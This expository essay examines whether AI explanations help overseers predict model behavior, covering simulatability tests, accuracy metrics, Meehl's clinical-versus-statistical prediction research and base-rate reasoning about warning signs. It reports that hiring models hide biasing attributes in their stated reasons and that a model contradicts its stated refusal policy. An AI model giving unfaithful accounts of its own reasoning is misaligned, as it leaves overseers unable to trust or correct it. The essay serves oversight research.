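# Why explanations often fail to improve predictions of AI behavior

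## How to test whether an explanation improves prediction

An explanation of an AI system's behavior is an account of why the system produced a particular output. It may be a list of the words that most influenced a decision, a paragraph the system wrote, or a description of the activity inside its neural network. People who oversee AI systems want explanations partly because knowing why a system did one thing should help them predict what it will do next. Researchers use the word "simulatability" for how well an observer can predict what a model will do. In many experiments, explanations improved simulatability only slightly or not at all.

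A company might use a language model to screen job applicants. The model receives a résumé and a job description and answers whether the company should interview the applicant. For one applicant, it answers no and explains that the applicant has too little experience managing staff. An overseer wants to know whether the model would have answered differently if the résumé had listed fluent Spanish, or if it had a woman's first name instead of a man's. Because the explanation mentions only management experience, the overseer may infer that neither change would matter. The way to test this inference is to make either change to the résumé and run the model again.

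Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a similar test on seven language models, using 1,336 pairings of résumé and job description. They changed one attribute at a time and compared the decisions. Several attributes shifted the acceptance rate by roughly three to five percentage points. QwQ-32B, for example, accepted 4 percentage points more applicants when the résumé showed stronger Spanish. The models cited these attributes as a reason in fewer than a third of the cases where the decision flipped, so an overseer who relied on their stated reasons would usually have had no warning of the effect.

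### The test, step by step

The target model is the AI system whose behavior someone wants to predict, and the predictor is the person, program or second AI model that predicts it.

1. The target model receives the original application and produces an answer and an explanation.
2. The researcher edits one or more details of the application. The edited version is a counterfactual.
3. The predictor sees the original application, the original answer and the edited application, and predicts the new answer.
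4. The predictor sees the same material plus the explanation, and predicts again.
5. The researcher runs the target model on the edited application and scores both predictions against what it does.

A prediction counts as correct when it matches the target model's answer, even if that answer is wrong or unfair. Predictors find this hard to keep in mind. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) explicitly told human participants to guess the answer of a "robot" and to set aside their own view of the right answer.

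Accuracy at step 3 is the baseline, and the change at step 4 is the uplift. The baseline predictor should get everything the overseer would have anyway, and studies differ on what that is. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave its baseline predictor the whole transcript of the exchange with the target model. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gave its baseline predictor only the question and the final answer, because the model's written reasoning was the explanation under test. An explanation could easily improve predictions made from the question and answer without improving those made from the whole transcript.

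The edits matter as much as the baseline. If they differ too much from the original, the predictor needs to know facts that no explanation of the original answer would contain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, borrow an example from earlier work in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier, and the predictor must then say whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. They avoided this problem by using counterfactuals from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. A language model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, so Karvonen and colleagues sampled many responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as changing a behavior only if it moved the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and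 as leaving it unchanged only if the shift was 15 points or less.

One objection to this test is that an overseer with access to the target model could run the edited application, as the researcher does in step 5, instead of predicting the result. Karvonen and colleagues concede the point and treat the test as a proxy. In practice, an overseer needs sound expectations about inputs that nobody has thought of running, and success on edits with known results is some evidence of such expectations.

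### New inputs and edited inputs

The hiring case is an example of counterfactual simulation, in which the predictor knows the model's answer to one input and must predict its answer to an edited version. In forward simulation, the predictor faces a new input, such as the next applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed both in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, but in their counterfactual task a person had to work out which change would alter the output. Hase and Bansal (2020) supplied the edit and asked for the result in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which is easier to do on a large scale.

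In a forward simulation test, an explanation may give away the answer if it explains the same input the predictor is asked about. LIME, a widely used method that approximates a complex model with a simple one around a single input, displays the predicted output along with its reasons. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained cases separate from the test cases. Their participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations attached and repeated the predictions, so only the explanations differed between the two rounds.

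### Kinds of explanation

Four kinds of explanation recur in this research. Feature attributions score how much each part of the input, such as a word or a sentence, influenced the answer. Self-explanations are the target model's own accounts of why it gave an answer. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces step by step before answering; many researchers count it as a self-explanation too. Descriptions of internal activity come from tools that translate the numbers inside the network, as it processes a text, into phrases or labeled features.

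Results for one kind of explanation do not carry over to another, or even to a different format of the same kind. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) presented attributions from a single method to an AI predictor in several formats. Naming the most influential sentence raised the predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 points, depending on the target model, while naming the most influential words changed it by about a point at most and sometimes lowered it.

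### Measuring the gain

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

This remains common practice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, trains one AI predictor with explanations and another without them, and compares their scores. But a predictor who is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

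NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the predictor gains 4 of a possible 20 points, so the NSG is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. The same 4-point gain from a baseline of 50% gives an NSG of only 8%. An NSG of 100% means that the explanation made prediction perfect, zero means that it didn't help, and a negative value means that predictions got worse. For example, a fall from 80% to 70% gives an NSG of −50%. Mayne and colleagues measured values between 11% and 37% across 18 target models.

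NSG becomes erratic when the baseline is close to 100%. With a baseline of 98%, one extra correct prediction in a hundred yields an NSG of 50%. A perfect score is also usually impossible, because no explanation can predict random variation in the target model's answers. Mayne and colleagues estimated that for Qwen3-32B, one of the models they studied, even a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would score only about 78%.

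Both measures are averages, so they can hide cases where an explanation makes a prediction worse. Hase and Potts classify individual cases. They call reasoning "actively helpful" when the predictor is right with it and wrong without it, and "actively harmful" when the reverse is true. A rise from 80 correct predictions to 84 could mean that the explanations corrected 4 predictions and made none wrong, or that they corrected 14 and made 10 wrong. An overseer would have good reason to treat these two results differently.

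### Why accuracy with the explanation proves nothing by itself

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which first applied counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations, measured how often predictions made with an explanation were right. It did not make the same measurement without the explanation, so it could not separate the explanation's contribution from what the predictor would have guessed anyway.

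Guessing can be very accurate. Suppose the overseer reads the explanations and correctly predicts the decisions on 95 of 100 edited applications. If only 5 of the edits change the decision, an overseer who reads nothing and always predicts the old decision also gets 95 right. The 5 in 100 is the base rate, which is how often a behavior occurs in a defined class of cases.

A predictor can also do well by solving the target model's task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had AI predictors forecast the output of programs that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. They chose the test items so that the target model had sorted half of them wrongly, which meant that a predictor that always named the correct category would score 0.5. Predictors given no explanations or examples of the target model's behavior, only a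 task description and the category names, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the target model's mistakes, presumably because a text that misleads one model often misleads another. On such data, a predictor given explanations could reach 70% accuracy even if the explanations didn't help.

A real gain in prediction accuracy doesn't necessarily show that an explanation describes how the target model works. Researchers sometimes replace the category names with neutral labels to stop predictors from solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It beat every genuine method, even though it contained no information about how the target model works.

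The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. In Hong and Roth's experiments on self-explanations, a weaker AI predictor gained about 30 points on average and a stronger one about 15, largely because the stronger one already predicted better without them. A gain measured with a weak predictor may therefore shrink as predictors improve.

When one outcome is rare, accuracy is a poor measure for both conditions, and many studies also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The predictor gives each case a probability that the edit changes the decision. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that AUROC equals the chance that a randomly drawn case where the decision changed gets a higher value than a randomly drawn case where it did not. Suppose one edit that changed the decision got a probability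 of 40%, and four that did not got 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The edit that changed the decision ranks above three of the other four, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The overseer who always expects the old answer gets 0.5, despite scoring 95% on accuracy. AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, so a predictor whose probabilities are all far too high can still score 1.

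### What the test leaves out

Explanations serve purposes that these numbers don't measure. A rejected applicant who wants to contest the decision needs a stated reason to dispute, even if that reason doesn't help anyone predict the next decision. An engineer debugging the model needs leads, which can be useful even if several are wrong for each one that finds the fault. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez discuss holding AI systems to account, including in court, and their examples include hiring algorithms.

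The best type of explanation can depend on its purpose. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that the explanations most faithful to the model were best for spotting its use of forbidden features, while robust explanations, which change little when the input changes slightly, were best for counterfactual simulation. An explanation can also improve prediction even if the model's reasons are bad. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that reports refusing every request that contains the word "bomb" and no others. That would be a silly policy, but an accurate report of it would make the model very easy to predict.

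An overseer also cannot judge predictive value by how good an explanation seems. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. They found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions, though they had too little data to rule out a modest link.

### Three ways to fail

An explanation may fail to improve prediction because it adds no new information. If the job description demands five years of management and the résumé shows none, an overseer learns nothing from being told that the applicant lacks management experience. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for the accuracy that a piece of evidence adds to the evidence already in hand. In this example, the explanation is true but its incremental validity is zero. Karvonen and colleagues found the same problem with three tools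 that describe internal activity, as many of the hints in the tools' output repeated what the predictor could already read in the transcript.

An explanation may also misdescribe what drove the behavior. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes this correctly, whether or not the answer was right. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. If the model then says that starfish don't swim, its explanation has misled the reader about the model. In a real case from Pres and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, then complied with a request to argue for ignoring non-Western thinkers.

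Finally, the explanation may be true and informative, but the predictor may overlook it, give it too much weight or draw the wrong inference from it. A null result alone doesn't show whether this happened or the explanation lacked information, as Poché and colleagues point out about their own small gains. Giving the same explanation to a different predictor helps, because if that one improves, the information was there. Single cases can be harder to classify. In Hong and Roth's comparison of explanation types, a target model reasoned from a passage that a man named El Temür had supposedly poisoned Kusala, a guest at a banquet. The edited question asked who was thought to have killed someone else, Tugh Temür. After reading the reasoning, the predictor sensibly inferred that the target model would find the question unanswerable. The target model instead answered "El Temür", which the predictor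 had guessed before it saw any explanation.

Poor use of good evidence is also the failure that researchers have studied the longest. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with fixed statistical rules since the 1950s.

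## Statistical rules against expert judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about forecasts of human behavior. Parole boards had to judge whether a prisoner would reoffend, colleges whether an applicant would pass, and psychiatrists whether a treatment would work. They usually read the file, thought about it and perhaps discussed it with colleagues, which Meehl called clinical prediction. The alternative was actuarial prediction, in which a fixed rule based on past outcomes turns the facts of a case into a forecast, much as an insurer's table turns a customer's age and health into a premium. Later writers also call this statistical or mechanical prediction, and they include rules that simply add up factors without fitting their weights to past cases.

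Meehl asked whether statistical rules or experts predict better when both start from the same facts. He distinguished gathering facts from combining them, and his question was only about combining them. A rule can use a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn, as long as someone records the impression in a fixed form, and an expert can combine test scores by intuition.

### How the studies worked

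In a typical study, an expert and a rule predict the outcomes of the same cases, and the researcher counts how often each is right. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the earliest known example in 1928, using parole records from Illinois. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 equally weighted factors, such as the type of offense and the work record, favored success on parole. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

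Prison psychiatrists had also judged the prisoners. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that the tally was correct for 86% of the men it expected to succeed and 51% of those it expected to fail. The corresponding figures were 85% and 30% for one psychiatrist, and 80% and 51% for another. The psychiatrists left some men unclassified, while the tally classified everyone. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives a slightly different account, in which the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the tally in predicting successes and far less accurate in predicting failures.

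In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counselors and a statistical equation each predicted the grades of incoming students. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors had both of these, along with an interviewer's notes, a personality inventory, a test of vocational interests, further aptitude tests and an eight-page form on matters such as siblings, hobbies and books in the home. They also interviewed each student themselves. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but for men the equation accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

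Statistical rules could also work with subjective evidence. In 1941 Wittman tested a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many items were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the full remissions, while the staff psychiatrists predicted 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes, so any resulting bias probably favored the psychiatrists.

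By 1954, researchers had compared statistical rules with expert judgment about 20 times. The rules did at least as well as the experts in every comparison but one, where the experts appeared to do better, and a later correction changed that result to a tie.

These studies did not test explanations. The test in the previous section gives the same predictor an additional piece of evidence, whereas Meehl's design keeps the evidence roughly constant and changes how it is combined. Sarbin's study comes closest to testing added evidence, because the counselors had much more material and their predictions were still no better than those based on two numbers. But the study does not show how the counselors would have done with only those two numbers, so the extra material may have helped them, hurt them or made no difference. This research therefore bears indirectly on AI explanations. It shows how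 well people use rich information about a single case, which is the kind of information an explanation provides.

### What the meta-analyses found

Grove and Meehl summarized a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared expert judgment with statistical rules, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy of firms. It excluded comparisons in which the experts could decline to judge hard cases. The experts had more information than the rule in most of the studies and never had less. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a tie unless the difference in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By this standard, the rule did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 64 were ties. The 8 studies in which the experts did better had no subject or profession in common. The experts' training and experience didn't make much difference to how they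 compared with the rule.

Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many studies, then, neither was substantially better, which still favors using the rule when it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a supervised clerk applying a formula.

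The experts did worse relative to the statistical formulas when the evidence included a clinical interview. This result has the most bearing on explanations of any in the meta-analysis, because an interview yields a detailed account of one person, partly in that person's own words. If such accounts gave experts insights that a formula could not use, the experts' disadvantage should have been smaller when they had an interview.

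This finding comes from comparing different studies, and the ones with interviews may have differed in other ways, such as posing harder questions. It also concerns relative performance, so it does not prove that interviews made the experts' own predictions worse. Dana and colleagues later tested that directly in an experiment described in a later section.

In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies from 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. Across the 48 comparisons in their strictest sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. According to Recht, 52% of the comparisons favored the statistical method, 38% showed similar performance and 10% favored the practitioners. The advantage varied with the type of prediction and the amount of information available to the practitioners and the formulas, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to any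 new setting.

Hiring and admissions are closer to the résumé-screening example. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies and measured accuracy as the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome predicted | Fixed rule | Expert judgment |
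|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and many had more information about the applicants than the rule used. For an employer that accepts 30% of applicants, Kuncel and colleagues estimate that combining the evidence by judgment loses about a quarter of the benefit of having a selection system. However, the figure for experts in the last row rests on only 161 students, and in one of its samples, with 38 students, faculty ratings beat the rule by 0.74 to 0.54. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas that fit one sample too closely, the rule's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse.

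Experts have clearly outperformed statistical rules in at least one field, intensive care. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies of predictions made within 24 hours of a patient's admission. It compared doctors with standard scoring systems by the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a predicted death among patients who died by the same odds among patients who survived. The doctors' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08), though both methods were only moderately accurate. A doctor at the bedside may notice signs that aren't among the fixed list of measurements used to calculate a score.

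### Why crude rules do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that people are good at choosing and recording evidence but bad at combining it. A 1972 study by Einhorn illustrates this. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn put them into a statistical formula.

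Combining several measures into one prediction is harder than it seems. Dawes compares two applicants to graduate school, one with an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. To choose well, a judge must know how widely each number varies among applicants and how strongly each predicts success, and few judges know either.

Judges are also inconsistent. They may give work history a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested a formula that removes this variation. The formula, a model of the judge, uses the weights that best reproduce the judge's own predictions, and it then makes the predictions instead. It is fitted without the true outcomes, so it contains no information about them that the judge lacked. Goldberg modeled 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality test profiles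 to tell psychosis from neurosis. For 26 of them, the model was more accurate than the psychologist.

A framework called the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s and Kuncel and colleagues adopt, makes it possible to work out when this will happen. Its standard equation splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

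Every term is a correlation. Re is the accuracy of the best linear formula for the available facts. Rs is the judge's consistency, meaning how closely the predictions follow the judge's own average weights. G is the agreement between the predictions from those weights and the best formula's predictions. C measures the judge's insight beyond the formula. It is high if the judge departs from the usual weights in the cases where the best formula goes wrong, and in the right direction.

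A model of the judge is perfectly consistent and has no extra insight, so its accuracy is G × Re. If G is 0.8, Re is 0.6 and Rs is 0.7, the model has an accuracy of 0.48, and a judge with no extra insight has an accuracy of 0.34. To match the model, the judge would need a C of about 0.25. Kuncel and colleagues report that in past research C was usually zero or very small.

One published exception involved 43 bank loan officers, who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of their judgments classified 72% correctly. Goldberg later rescaled some financial ratios that had very uneven distributions and reanalyzed the data. This time, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on, so a formula's success can depend on how people prepare its inputs.

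The exact weights in a statistical formula often matter less than one would expect. Dawes used test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. A formula with fitted weights correlated 0.38 with the ratings when tested on students it had not been fitted to. Putting the three factors on a common scale and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19, although Dawes could compute this for only 23 of the students. Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimated that they need at least 15 or 20 cases per factor to become the better choice.

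Dawes also reports a formula for marital happiness, which subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they make love. In one study of 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy couples made love at least as often as they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love. The formula is simple, but someone had to know which two things to count. Overseers of AI systems could similarly answer fixed questions about each explanation and use a rule, rather than their own judgment, to combine the answers, as a later section discusses.

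### The broken leg

Many practitioners objected that statistics about groups don't apply to individuals. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life determine whether he will. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of someone forced to play Russian roulette who can choose between a revolver with one live round in its six chambers and a revolver with five. Nobody in that position would consider the odds irrelevant just because they will pull the trigger only once.

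Meehl raised a harder case. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. Then the researcher learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilized in a hip cast. Sticking to 84% would be absurd. Broken legs are too rare to include in the formula, but there are many different rare facts like this, and together they could affect a good share of cases. An expert who notices them should be able to improve on the rule.

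Grove and Meehl reply that experts who could reliably spot broken-leg cases would beat the rule overall. Suppose a rule gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert overrides it in 20 cases. Each correct override fixes one of the rule's errors, and each mistaken one spoils a correct prediction. If 12 overrides are correct, the expert finishes with 74 right, but if only 8 are, the expert finishes with 66. In the comparative studies, experts seldom beat the rule, so their overrides must usually be wrong at least as often as they are right.

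The argument is sound for overrides as a whole, but Grove and Meehl concede that it does not separate two kinds of override. Experts sometimes disagree with a rule because they have noticed a special fact, and sometimes because they have weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. The overrides based on special facts could be mostly right, with their benefit hidden by a larger number of careless ones. In that case, forbidding them would make the experts' predictions even worse. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds. If one showed that overrides based on special facts improve predictions, they would advise experts to follow the rule by default and override it only when the evidence is very clear.

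A broken leg meets that standard because it is almost certain both that the leg is in a cast and that a person in a hip cast will stay at home. An explanation of an AI system could occasionally be as strong. If the overseer of the hiring model learned that a filter in the software rejects every résumé longer than two pages, the model's usual acceptance rate would no longer matter for a three-page résumé. But the overseer would have to be sure that the filter exists and is switched on. When a model writes that an applicant lacks management experience, the overseer cannot be sure that this determined the decision or that it will determine the next one.

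Grove and Meehl's arithmetic also weights all errors equally. Suppose the expert's 20 overrides all flag cases that the rule had classified as safe, and 8 of them are correct. The overrides lower accuracy by 4 points. But if missing a dangerous case is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, they prevent 80 units of harm and cause 12. An overseer who cares about rare disasters would prefer this expert to the more accurate rule.

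### When the result holds

A rule can also account for some errors being worse than others, if someone specifies how much worse in advance. If a missed danger is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the policy with the least expected harm is to raise an alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The expert in the example might do worse than a rule with that threshold.

Recht generalizes this point. Meehl's question, in Recht's account, assumes a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. It also assumes that judges of the contest score the predictions only on average. Under these conditions, statistical rules win almost by definition. The proof begins by grouping all cases with the same recorded data, x. Any method that uses only those data must make the same prediction, p, for every case in the group. If S(p, 1) is the cost of that prediction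 when the event happens and S(p, 0) the cost when it does not, the average cost within the group is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

where q is the share of the group in which the event happens. The best prediction depends only on q and on the costs. When the cost is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, for example, the best prediction is q itself. Nobody knows q in advance, but the rate among similar past cases is a reasonable estimate if the future resembles the past.

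Recht calls the game rigged because measuring success by an average already favors a method based on averages. The proof sets a limit on how well anyone can predict from the recorded data alone, but it does not show how far short of that limit experts will fall. The evidence for that comes from the studies of inconsistency and poor weighting. The limit also does not apply to an expert who knows something that the data omit, such as a doctor who has examined the patient.

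Recht warns that statistical predictions lose accuracy as populations change, sometimes within a few years, and says technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried, at least about hiring. They point out that job demands have been quite stable over time and that formulas still work when the correct weights change, as long as no factor switches from helping to hurting. AI systems may be closer to Recht's case, since a developer can replace a model overnight, and the old model's record of behavior may not apply to the new one.

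Recht is also concerned about the people the decisions affect. A doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that the score leaves out, and the result in a person's own case matters more to them than the average. Recht therefore wants to keep some human discretion, even where a rule would score better.

Predicting whether the hiring model will change its answer when a résumé gains a line about Spanish is the kind of problem Meehl studied. There are two possible answers, the résumés and past decisions are already in a computer, and an overseer can check the predictions over hundreds of cases. A simple count of how often similar edits changed the decision may therefore be hard to beat. An overseer who wants to know what might go wrong when a hospital starts using a new model has no list of outcomes, no record of similar cases and little interest in the average. Meehl thought human expertise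 was indispensable for such open-ended questions.

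## When added evidence can beat the base rate

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected payoff. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the idea in a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson and in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

An ideal reasoner, in this sense, gives every relevant possibility a probability, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose the reasoner can look at some evidence, with possible results e, before choosing an action a. Looking first gives an expected payoff of

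Σ P(e) × max over a of E[payoff of a | e]

and choosing without looking gives

max over a of Σ P(e) × E[payoff of a | e]

A reasoner who looks at the evidence before acting can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can still take the same action whatever the result. They can expect to do better if some possible result would lead them to a better action.

The theorem applies only when gathering and using the evidence takes no time or other resources, but an explanation might take an hour to read. Gathering the evidence also must not change the outcome, so the theorem would not apply if asking a model to explain itself altered its later behavior. Finally, the reasoner calculates the expected payoff from probabilities that may be wrong. An overseer who greatly overestimates the reliability of a model's explanations may expect reading them to improve decisions when it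 actually makes them worse.

Apart from such cases, if an explanation makes predictions worse on average, the predictor has misread it or given it the wrong weight. People make these mistakes even when they know a good rule. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an experiment in which people judged which of two baseball players had won a Most Valuable Player award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following this rule every time would have produced 14 correct answers. Participants who knew a lot about baseball and those who knew little both averaged fewer than 14, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

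### A warning sign against the base rate

*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) gives a rule for when a sign on a psychological test improves on the base rate. The same rule applies to a warning sign in an explanation.

Let P be the base rate of a behavior, and let it be below one half. Without any sign, the best yes-or-no policy is to predict that the behavior will never occur, which is right in a share 1 − P of cases. Someone who follows the sign changes the prediction to "yes" whenever it appears. This corrects an error in a share P × (true-positive rate) of all cases, and it spoils a correct prediction in a share (1 − P) × (false-positive rate). Following the sign therefore improves accuracy only if

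true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate > (1 − P) ÷ P

Suppose a company forbids its hiring model to consider an applicant's sex, and 50 of 1,000 decisions violate the rule. An overseer treats an explanation as a warning if it mentions a vague quality such as "fit". Such explanations accompany 60% of violations and 10% of compliant decisions.

| | Violations | Compliant decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
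| Explanation contains the warning | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No warning | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are violations, and a warning appears in 30 of the violations and 95 of the 950 compliant decisions. An overseer who always predicts compliance is right 950 times. One who predicts a violation only when the warning appears correctly predicts 30 violations and 855 compliant decisions, for a total of 885. The warning is six times as common among violations as among compliant decisions, but with a base rate of 5%, it would have to be more than 19 times as common for the second overseer to do better than the first.

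The warning is still informative. The odds of a violation start at 1 to 19, and the warning multiplies them by 6, giving 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%. An ideal reasoner would raise the estimate from 5% to 24%, still predict compliance, and get 950 predictions right. The overseer who got 885 right correctly saw that the warning made a violation more likely but overlooked that a violation was still unlikely.

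A company that can inspect only 125 decisions should inspect the ones with the warning. It would find 30 violations, compared with about 6 in a random sample of the same size. The warning can also be worth acting on when one kind of error does more harm than the other. The right-hand side of the rule is then multiplied by the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed violation does 10, the required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9. Always predicting compliance then causes 500 units of harm, raising an alarm on every decision causes 950, and following the warning causes 295.

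### The same explanation at different base rates

The rarer the behavior, the fewer false alarms an overseer can tolerate. The last column below assumes the warning still catches 60% of violations.

| Base rate | Ratio the warning must exceed | False-positive rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 25% | 3 | 20% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

This makes it risky to apply an experimental result to real use. Suppose a researcher tests the warning on 500 violations and 500 compliant decisions. Always predicting compliance gets 500 right and following the warning gets 750, an uplift of 25 percentage points. At the company, where violations make up 5% of decisions, following the same warning lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. The warning's AUROC is 0.75 in both places, counting ties as half, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

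Overseers can also narrow down the cases before they read any explanations. If the warning's error rates stay the same in a group of decisions where 20% are violations, following it predicts 840 of 1,000 decisions correctly, compared with 800 for always predicting compliance.

Several weak warnings together can justify predicting a violation even when one alone does not. If a second warning is also six times as common among violations as among compliant decisions, it raises the odds of a violation from 6 to 19 to 36 to 19, a probability of 65%. This multiplication is valid only if the two warnings are independent both among violations and among compliant decisions. Much of the output of interpretability tools repeats what the overseer has already read in the transcript, and such repetition does not change the odds. The relevant ratio is therefore how much more common a warning is among violations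 than among compliant decisions with similar transcripts.

### How a narrative changes a judge's accuracy

The rule of Meehl and Rosen covers a single sign. An overseer who reads a whole narrative has many facts to combine, and the lens model equation from the previous section can show where the extra reading helps or hurts:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The judge's accuracy (r) depends on how well the recorded facts predict the outcome (Re), how closely the judge's weights match the best ones (G), how consistently the judge applies their own weights (Rs), and how much insight the judge has beyond the formula (C). Because of the square roots, C can add little when the facts already predict the outcome almost perfectly or the judge never departs from their usual weights.

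Suppose an overseer predicts a model's behavior from a few recorded facts, with Re at 0.70, G at 0.95, Rs at 0.90 and C at 0. The accuracy is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 0.60. The overseer then starts reading a narrative explanation of each case. Vivid details draw attention away from the best facts, which lowers G to 0.90. This distraction varies from case to case, which lowers Rs to 0.70. The first term of the equation is now 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 0.44. The two square roots multiply to 0.51, so to make up the lost 0.16, the narrative would have to give the overseer enough insight to raise C to about 0.31.

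That is a lot by the standards of past research. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and has the same main findings. In the earlier version the averages were:

| Term | Average |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judges (r) | 0.55 |
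| Match with the best formula's weights (G) | 0.81 |
| Predictability of the outcome (Re) | 0.79 |
| Consistency of the judge (Rs) | 0.80 |
| Insight beyond the formula (C) | 0.05 |

A formula that copied each judge's own weights would have averaged 0.64, which is 0.09 more than the judges themselves.

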